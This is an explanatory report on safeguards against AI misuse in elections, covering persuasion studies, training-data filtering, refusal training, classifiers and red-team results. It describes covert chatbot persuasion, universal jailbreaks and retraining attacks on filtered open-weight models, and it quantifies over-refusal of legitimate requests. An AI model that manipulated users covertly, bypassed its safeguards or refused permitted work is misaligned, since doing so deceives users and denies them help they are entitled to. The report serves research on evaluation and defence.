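In February 2019, years before it had a framework, OpenAI made the best-known decision to delay a model's release. Its language model GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of coherent text. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), the company warned that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and fraudulent messages. It published a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, its training data and its training code. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

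OpenAI and outside partners used the nine months to study the risks, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the results. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text. Text from the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

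OpenAI could not watch what users did with a model on their own computers, so it had to look for public traces of misuse and could have missed some. As with the calm elections of 2024, the lack of visible misuse therefore does not show that the precaution worked.

The timing gives some reason to doubt that the delay prevented much misuse. From August, anyone could download a smaller version whose text readers found almost as credible as the full model's. That same month two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size copy. Would-be propagandists had a close substitute for more than two months before the official release, yet no wave of abuse came to light, probably because demand was low. Still, the staged release gave researchers time to build detectors and study the smaller versions, and that time might have mattered with a more useful model.

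### How researchers test persuasion

OpenAI worried that GPT-2 could be used to mass-produce text. Most recent research examines a different danger, that chatbots could change people's minds in conversation. Researchers ask participants for their opinion on an issue, then randomly assign some to chat with a model instructed to change it. The others usually chat about something neutral. Everyone then answers the question again, and the difference between the two groups is the persuasive effect.

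The largest such study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. It tested 19 models with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale in a typical condition. When the researchers contacted participants again a month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

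Models persuaded best when told to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions reached 15.9 points, but almost 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The team also took a small open-weight model and added a second program that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the GPT-4o of August 2024. A large developer therefore could not keep this ability from others by withholding a persuasive model.

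*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025), studied chatbot persuasion in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and in a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Participants exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a chatbot. In the American trial, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* reports that this trial had about 2,300 participants and that opposition voters in Canada and Poland shifted by around ten points. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, by Vargiu and Nai, estimates that political advertising shifts vote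 choices by less than one point.

That comparison is between a chatbot in an experiment and advertisements in real campaigns. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by testing both in the same survey, with 19,145 participants across two experiments. In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The chatbot's lead is much smaller than the figures from separate studies suggest, and participants also spent longer with the chatbot than with the video.

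The models in that first experiment, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, accepted every persuasion task. OpenAI says in its transparency report that it trains ChatGPT to refuse targeted political persuasion. The researchers used their own chat window, not ChatGPT, so the result does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement, but it shows that a rule for one product may do little to restrict the underlying model.

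Newer frontier models also changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study of 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults, who talked with a chatbot for about seven minutes and could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. The chats raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, mostly by getting people who already supported the cause to sign.

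### From a paid conversation to a campaign

Participants in these experiments were paid, and those in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out. A campaign has to find voters who are willing to talk to its chatbot. If a chatbot moves each person it talks to by 10 points, 2% of voters talk to it, and 40% of the effect survives until election day, average opinion moves by 0.08 points. The figure for reach is invented, but the example shows why a large effect per conversation can have very little effect on an election. Voters also hear from the other side and may distrust the chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuades less when people believe it is politically biased.

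*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a field experiment from November 2026 that measured the gap directly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

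Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of votes and the hidden persuasion about 1%, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Velez and colleagues attribute the difference to the chatbot having too few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mention basic income, so the team added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% never encountered the subject. But exposure explains only part of the gap. If the arguments had no effect on people who never saw them, the effect on the other 60% was about 0.057 standard deviations, only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A brief remark in a chat about household budgets is a weaker treatment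 than several minutes of argument. Participants in the open conversation also answered immediately afterwards, before any of the effect could fade.

This is the best evidence so far on everyday use, although the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to change. It also covers only one form of misuse, in which somebody controls the chatbot that voters use. A propagandist who has a model write thousands of posts or scripts faces other obstacles, which none of these experiments measured.

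### Who should deal with persuasion

OpenAI used to test its models for persuasion risk, and the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), included thresholds for it. The company removed those thresholds in April 2025. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI addresses the risk through three other measures: the Model Spec, which is its document on how models should behave; a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, without specifying which ones, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for marking AI content.

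Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for it, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In the current version of Google's framework (3.1, April 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, to the point where severe harm can reasonably be expected. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

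OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 still leaves out persuasion, but the company has since brought the subject back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice. This second document lists harmful manipulation as a risk and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It describes tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before release.

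Google and OpenAI disagree more about how to respond to the danger of manipulation than about the danger itself. Google writes that manipulation causes harm more slowly than other risks and that society can defend itself. It concludes that costly extra security for the model is unnecessary, but it still tests for manipulation. OpenAI sees similar considerations as reasons to handle the risk by other means.

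Critics told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI was giving up too early. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other institutes, said persuasion could be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded TrueMedia, a group that fights AI fakes, called the change a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that no public information campaign could cope with a model at OpenAI's old "Critical" level, meaning one that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. He accepts that society must handle milder forms of persuasion, but says a company has to measure a risk long before it becomes a problem.

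By contrast, an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, considered usage rules a reasonable tool because persuasion is hard to test before release and harder to define than help with a weapon. The field experiment supports this view, since a model's score in a paid conversation poorly predicted its influence in everyday use. But monitoring cannot replace an early warning, because it finds misuse only after someone has begun it, and only where the company can see it. A persuasion test that predicts harm poorly can still reveal a sudden jump in ability from one model to the next, and Mowshowitz wants to use it for that purpose.

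Google's test also has a gap, because it does not assess the model as a tool for producing deceptive material for influence campaigns. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), who describe the test's method in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measure only what happens when a person talks to the model. OpenAI identifies the use of models in influence campaigns as a danger but relies mostly on monitoring to address it. So neither company's current framework sets a capability threshold for the misuse that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 in 2019.

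### What a passed test predicts

Passing a test for dangerous capabilities is most informative when misuse requires a rare ability. If a model cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen, even with its refusals removed and good tools attached, users are unlikely to get that help from it until somebody finds a better way to use it. Election deception mostly requires ordinary abilities, such as writing a convincing post or drawing a street scene. Any commercially useful model has these abilities, so a capability test cannot rule out this misuse. Tests of whether a model refuses particular requests, such as Anthropic's tests on election misuse, are more relevant.

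A passing result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o and found the newer one 3.5 points more persuasive, although the two were thought to be the same size. They estimated that training a model with a hundred times more computing power would add only 3.2 points. Google decides whether an updated model needs a full new assessment partly by its size and its scores on general benchmarks, but a change in the last stage of training could make a model more persuasive without affecting either.

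Test results for one topic or country may not apply to others. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, comparing a Gemini model with one-sided information cards. The model was most effective at changing financial decisions and least effective on health, and Indian participants usually responded differently from British and American ones. King (2026), presenting the study for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

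How risky a model appears also depends on what the test measures. When Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, these appeared in 30.3% of its replies on public policy, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Counting manipulative phrases would have made the first version look far more dangerous, yet the two changed participants' views on policy about equally. Measuring opinions can also mislead. In the petition experiments, the conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. A model could therefore pass a test of its effect on attitudes and still be unusually good at getting supporters to act.

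Companies can correct some of these errors after release. Google says it may revise its risk assessments and safeguards when monitoring turns up new information, including incidents. The benefit depends on how much misuse the company can see.

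## Leaving harmful material out of the training data

Data filtering, the earliest safeguard, is meant to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous ability at all, whereas tests before release can reveal the ability only after training. If filtering works, a user who gets past the model's refusals, or retrains an open-weight model to remove them, should find little dangerous ability to misuse.

### Where to set the cut-off

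A classifier scores every document or image in the training data for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer chooses a cut-off, removes whatever scores above it and trains the model on the rest. To measure the filter's effect, the developer needs a second model trained in the same way on the unfiltered data. Comparing the two models' test results shows how much the filter reduced the harmful ability and whether it also reduced useful ones. Companies rarely publish this comparison, perhaps because training a large model twice is expensive.

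No cut-off separates harmful from harmless material perfectly. In an invented example, 10,000 of a million documents are harmful. A low cut-off removes 9,500 of them (95%), but the developer also loses 79,200 useful documents (8% of the harmless ones). With a higher cut-off, the developer loses only 4,950 useful documents (0.5%), but the filter catches just 70% of the harmful ones, leaving 3,000 in the data instead of 500.

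Even 500 harmful documents left in the training data may be too many, because models can learn from very little text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2 picked up basic French from a few phrases scattered through English documents. A filter with a low cut-off also removes useful documents, and these are likely to resemble the harmful ones, so a filter for bioweapons will damage a model's knowledge of biology much more than its knowledge of law.

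### Stable Diffusion and sexual images

The first version of Stability AI's open-weight image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on many sexual images, and users could easily switch off the filter that checked finished pictures. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, the company used a classifier to estimate the probability that each training image was unsafe, and removed those that scored above 0.1.

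Users soon complained that the new version drew people badly, and many kept using version 1.5. They also complained that it could no longer imitate particular artists, but that was mainly due to a new component for reading prompts. Two weeks later Stability released version 2.1. The company said its filter had been too cautious and had greatly reduced the number of people in the data. To make version 2.1, it trained version 2.0 further with the cut-off at 0.98, which excluded only images the classifier rated almost certain to be unsafe.

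Stability again filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. The Medium version, released in June 2024, often drew people lying on grass with mangled limbs. Many users blamed the filter, though they had no version trained on unfiltered data for comparison. Stability admitted that the release had fallen short of expectations and followed it with version 3.5 in October.

Filtering the training data made Stable Diffusion 2.0 worse at producing sexual images. The effect on misuse is much less clear, because users already had version 1.5 on their computers and Stability could not take it back.

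### Deep Ignorance

Stability never publicly released a filtered and an unfiltered model that were otherwise the same. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and measured that knowledge with questions on related but fairly harmless biology topics.

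The full filter has two steps. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of keywords, which a language model drew up from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of documents pass this step. In the second, a classifier selects which of the flagged documents to remove, so a document can mention pathogens and still stay in. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

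The team also tried a cruder filter that removed every document the keywords flagged. These made up 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, which used more specialised text. A milder variant added the classifier in the final phase only, and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

It was hard to measure what the models didn't know, because a model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing at random. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology in tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects.

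The filter's main advantage was its resistance to retraining. The team attacked its own models by retraining them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models whose safeguards were added after training. One of those later safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It failed even when the team retrained the model on harmless encyclopedia text, which did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed material.

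Ten thousand steps still takes little computing power. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more trouble finding good data. The harmless questions and documents used in this research cost more than $200,000 to make, and real weapons material would presumably be harder to assemble.

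Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models did well on questions when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods complement each other, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text. An attacker who already has the right document could read it without a chatbot. A company that runs its own model could benefit from this weakness by giving trusted biologists access to a database that other users cannot search.

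### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents wastes a lot of good text, because a harmful passage may take up only two sentences of a long article. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving the neighbouring field of biology. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and, at one size, tested cut-offs that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

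Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. This is encouraging for developers of much larger models, although nobody has shown that the trend continues beyond 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

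Filtering medical material out of the training data can make it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, a model trained with Rathi and Radford's most thorough form of token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think a model can easily learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. But filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who removes a whole field may struggle to train a model to refuse only part of it.

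Changing the order of the training data might also help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes an experiment that trained a model on one task before another. The model stored the two tasks in separable parts of its network, which made later refusal training more precise.

Companies' disclosures about their own filters are much vaguer. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training. Such statements are evidence of adoption, the first of the four levels.

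### The hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published a rare comparison for a commercial model. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the training text and to security tasks the model practised on. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

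Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts to the training data and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

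The filter lowered K3.1 Pro's result by 9.5 percentage points compared with the unfiltered version. Even with the filter, the result rose 47.7 points from one generation to the next. Without it, the rise would have been 57.2 points, so the filter cancelled about a sixth of the increase. The 9.5-point figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to filter the next model, while a network administrator who wants to know whether attackers now have better tools needs the 47.7-point figure.

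The drop is small compared with the results of *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps partly because the filter was applied late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so filtering the added data could not undo what K3 had already learned. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, since a model that can find a bug in order to fix it can already do much of what exploiting it requires.

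Moonshot's stated aim was only that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). Moonshot reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. Kimi would have beaten that score without the filter, but the released version does not. If the test is a fair guide, an attacker who already had DeepSeek's model gained little from Kimi, and the filter mattered more than the 9.5-point difference alone suggests. But a single in-house test is weak evidence for that conclusion.

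Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the full attack on one small network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so a real company might be harder to break into. The tests show that the released model is still a capable attacker, but not how much more dangerous it would have been without the filtering.

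### Why deception is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. When other researchers filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, the results were disappointing, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. The hypothesis would explain this, because toxicity is a way of behaving that requires no rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues did not test deception, but it looks much more like toxicity than like virology.

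Rathi and Radford mention that developers would like a model to write good prose but be unable to help with disinformation campaigns. Their own method depends on medical language being recognisable, but a false report that a polling station has closed can use exactly the same words as a true one. The false report is deceptive because the station is open and the writer knows it, and a classifier that scores the text cannot detect either fact.

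Deception requires ordinary abilities that models learn from ordinary data. A model learns news style from news articles, which also teach it a good deal about the world. An image generator learns to draw a polling station from photographs of school halls, signs and people queueing. Removing enough of this material to prevent election fakes would ruin the model for almost everyone else, and Stability's experience suggests that the damage would spread to other abilities.

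A developer could remove every known election hoax from the training data and still prevent very little, because propagandists supply the lie themselves. The Gizmodo reporter Pearl made up a case of ballot fraud in Duluth, and ChatGPT drew it without needing information about any real or rumoured fraud.

Faces are a partial exception, because an image generator not trained on photographs of a particular candidate cannot draw a good likeness from the name alone. Removing photographs of politicians from the training data could therefore make some deepfakes harder to produce. But it would also hinder satire and honest illustration, and many tools let users get around it by uploading a photograph of the candidate.

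## Training models to refuse and filtering requests and answers

Because filtering the training data can do little against deception, developers also train the model to refuse some uses of its abilities. They then add classifiers to catch harmful requests and answers that this training misses.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model that has only been trained on internet text will continue almost any prompt, including one for a fake notice that election day has moved. Refusal training usually changes this in two stages. In the first, the developer collects example requests and writes an approved answer to each. The approved answer might be a short refusal and an offer to explain the real voting rules if the request is for the fake notice, or the leaflet itself if the request is for a leaflet supporting a school bond. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers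 like these more likely.

In the second stage, the model writes its own answers to new requests. People or other AI models score the answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds that score well. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes rewarding the company's Claude models this way for answers that reflect a chosen set of values.

The scores must reward correct help as well as correct refusals, because otherwise a model could get full marks by refusing everything. Suppose a developer gives one point for correct help or a correct refusal, takes away one point for refusing a legitimate request, and takes away five for helping with a harmful one. If a request has a probability p of being harmful, helping earns 1 − 6p points on average and refusing earns 2p − 1, so refusing scores higher when p exceeds 25%. If the developer raises the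 penalty for harmful help to 17 points, refusing scores higher when p exceeds 10%, and training will push the model to turn away requests that are 85% likely to be legitimate.

The model has learned a tendency and does not look up these points when somebody uses it, so it may answer one wording of a request and refuse another. Companies often reinforce the training with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that their product adds to every conversation.

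### Adding classifiers

Classifiers can check both the user's request and the model's answer, and the product blocks or flags anything that scores above a cut-off. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety document for those two products, both use the same underlying model, and Fable, the public version, adds classifiers.

Developers use both refusal training and classifiers because they fail in different ways. A user who talks the model into cooperating still has to get past the classifier. Developers can also update a classifier without retraining the model. But a classifier can only stop an answer or let it through, while a trained model can help with the lawful part of a request and decline the rest.

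Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model gave a harmful answer to 3.66% of harmful requests when tested without a system prompt or classifiers. Adding a classifier that caught nine in ten harmful requests would cut this to about 0.37% if its misses were unrelated to the model's. But a well-disguised request is likely to get past both the model and the classifier, so the real figure would probably be between 0.37% and 3.66%.

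Companies guard against misuse more closely in some subjects than in others. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, limits on who can be exempt from them, and rewards for reporting ways around them. For elections, it describes classifiers that detect signs of a violation and a team that investigates coordinated abuse. It does not say whether the election classifiers block an answer before the user sees it.

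### The cost of refusing too much

Making either layer stricter would also make it refuse more legitimate requests. The Opus 5 system card shows this tradeoff for the system prompt in Anthropic's consumer app. Its test requests cover 16 areas of the company's rules in seven languages, and the legitimate ones deal with sensitive subjects.

| Model and setting | Harmful requests handled safely | Legitimate requests refused |
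|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, no system prompt | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Opus 5, consumer app | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5, no system prompt | 96.65% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5, consumer app | 99.20% | 1.54% |

In the app, where it has a system prompt, Opus 5 gave 60% fewer harmful answers than it did without one, but refused legitimate requests about five times as often. The system prompt may not explain the whole change, because Opus 5 always reasons before it answers in the app, while the figures without a system prompt are averages of runs with and without reasoning.

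Even an over-refusal rate of 0.47% can mean many refusals, because legitimate requests probably far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose one sensitive request in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million requests, the app's settings would then prevent 22 harmful answers and refuse about 3,800 additional legitimate requests, or roughly 170 for each harmful answer prevented. Those refusals would be well worth it if each harmful answer helped somebody build a weapon, but they are much harder to justify if the harmful answers are misleading campaign slogans.

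Models that refuse similar shares of harmful requests can differ in how well they handle legitimate ones. In Anthropic's test of its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious hacking requests and Opus 5 refused 89.0%, but Sonnet 5 succeeded on only 91.6% of legitimate security tasks, compared with 99.8% for Opus 5. Better training can reduce refusals of legitimate requests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 handled harmful requests about as safely as Sonnet 5 and refused only 0.01% of legitimate ones.

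### Anthropic's election tests

In April 2026 Anthropic published results for two models on 600 election requests. Half were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%). Because the test included legitimate requests, a model that refused everything would score only 50%.

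Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a model that failed on 1% of such harmful requests would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. The test is also now too easy to separate good models from better ones. In July, Opus 5 declined every harmful request in the set and, without a system prompt, refused 0.17% of the legitimate ones.

Misuse is harder to prevent in longer conversations. In the April tests, Anthropic also simulated users who worked step by step towards an influence operation, with fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt and monitoring that it adds after release.

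The July system card introduced a more specific set of conversations about elections, with twelve scenarios that include targeting voters by personality, writing code to clone officials' voices, and packaging invented claims to go viral. Anthropic ran each scenario ten times with different simulated users, who gradually asked for more. Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 91% of conversations. The percentage does not show whether a failed conversation produced finished propaganda or one careless sentence.

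The system prompt, which helped with single harmful requests, made no clear difference in these conversations. With it, Opus 5 stayed at 91%, Sonnet 5 fell from 91% to 87%, and Opus 4.8 rose from 90% to 93%. The margins of error are three to five points, so these changes could all be due to chance.

### A whole campaign, with and without safeguards

In Anthropic's most informative test, a model has to run an entire influence campaign by itself. The company first ran the test before launching Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview. Its latest models refused nearly every task with their training and safeguards in place. Without safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks.

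For Opus 5, Anthropic made the test harder. The model works on simulated social media platforms, where it has to obtain phone numbers and email addresses, open accounts, post, read replies and track its audience over several weeks. The platforms ban accounts and limit how often they can post, and the person in charge may change the goal halfway through. In one scenario the aim is to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other to inflame divisions between groups within a country.

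A "helpful-only" version of Opus 5, trained much less to refuse, ran each scenario eight times at the highest difficulty. Its median scores were 23.5 out of 32 for voter suppression and 26 for division. The fully trained version refused to take part. Anthropic concludes that even the helpful-only model would need substantial human direction in a real campaign, but the card gives no score at which a model would count as able to run one alone.

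Like OpenAI's test of its image filters, this design isolates the effect of the safeguards on the model's behaviour. If Anthropic had tested only the finished model, a refusal could have hidden a lack of ability, in which case the safeguards would have prevented nothing. The helpful-only version has much of the ability, so the full model's refusal must come mainly from its safeguards. However, the April comparison can't show which safeguard caused the refusal, because Anthropic removed the safeguards together.

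No real person read the posts in this test, so the score can't show whether a campaign would have persuaded anyone or kept voters at home. Anthropic also wrote the tasks, built the platforms and chose how to score the results. Most importantly, both scenarios openly break Anthropic's rules. The test shows that Opus 5 declines to run a campaign when someone plainly asks it to, but real operators may seldom do that. They could hide the purpose, ask for only part of the work, and do the rest by hand or with another model.

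### Chatbots and people who believe false claims

Outside researchers have more often tested whether chatbots will endorse a falsehood that the user seems to believe. In its study of February to August 2026, the Brennan Center tested six chatbots with false claims taken from the profiles and posts of people who deny election results. Ahmed reports that all six declined to endorse the claims, even when the testers pressed them. Norden, who had feared that the chatbots would agree with users to please them, told Hendrix that they often praised the user's patriotism but then presented the facts.

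A second study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), produced similar results. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation, asked six models 50 leading questions about disputed claims in ten US states. In English, the models refuted the claim in 91% of the 300 answers and affirmed it in four, or about 1%. The 91% is not directly comparable with the Brennan Center's clean result, because refuting a claim is harder than declining to endorse it, and most of the remaining answers were ambiguous. The institute asked each question once and did not press the models further, so the Brennan Center's repeated questioning is a useful complement.

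Many of these claims are old, and journalists have spent years debunking them. The models did worse on vaguer concerns than on specific past allegations, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that they might do worse still on new or very local rumours. A test by the American broadcaster NPR gives some reassurance about new claims. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR asked several popular chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all of them corrected the premise.

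Chatbots can reject a conspiracy theory and still get details wrong. Norden's team found a factual error in one in three responses. Claude, for instance, correctly explained why a single bribed election worker could not rig a result, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. In the institute's study, 12% of English answers to ordinary voting questions were outdated or inaccurate, and Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for election day. These mistakes are not misuse, and stricter refusals would do little to prevent them.

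A chatbot may refuse to endorse a lie but still help someone spread one. When the institute asked six models about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's mail ballots, in North Carolina, only Grok refuted the misleading claim. But when the Brennan Center asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for deceptive election images, Grok wrote them, while most chatbots refused.

All the chatbots had earlier given advice on making such content convincing, and most stopped helping only when the team asked for prompts in bulk. Grok's answer included a warning that some of the material could lead to civil unrest, but also the line "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." Norden suspects that this line came from the instructions xAI publishes for Grok, which prohibit help with nuclear weapons, for example, but do not mention election disinformation. In later runs,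 Grok left out the line but still wrote the prompts, so the missing rule may be only part of the explanation. Ahmed wants companies to treat election content with extra caution.

### How long safeguards hold against experts

Persistent and skilled users get past refusals, so the time they need is a useful measure of a safeguard. The best-known independent figure comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which sums up two years of testing by the British institute AISI. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides the safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested, but some systems had become much harder to break. For biological misuse, the time an expert needed rose 40-fold between two leading models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable,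 report finds* (2025).

Several hours of expert work would deter a curious amateur, but a state-backed group could easily do it. An expert can also pass a finished technique to others, who then need far less time. The increase applies only to certain models and kinds of request, so it provides little evidence about election propaganda.

More recent tests suggest that the strongest protections can hold for longer. Anthropic hired three outside firms to try to get past the safeguards on an early version of Opus 5 and make it complete hacking tasks. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and succeeded on one task, using an approach that Anthropic does not expect to work easily on other tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and succeeded on none. Gray Swan's automated attacker also succeeded on none, after 150 attempts at each task. For election misuse, the Opus 5 system card relies on Anthropic's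 own simulated users, so it gives no comparable estimate of how long a determined person would need to get past the safeguards.

### Requests that look legitimate

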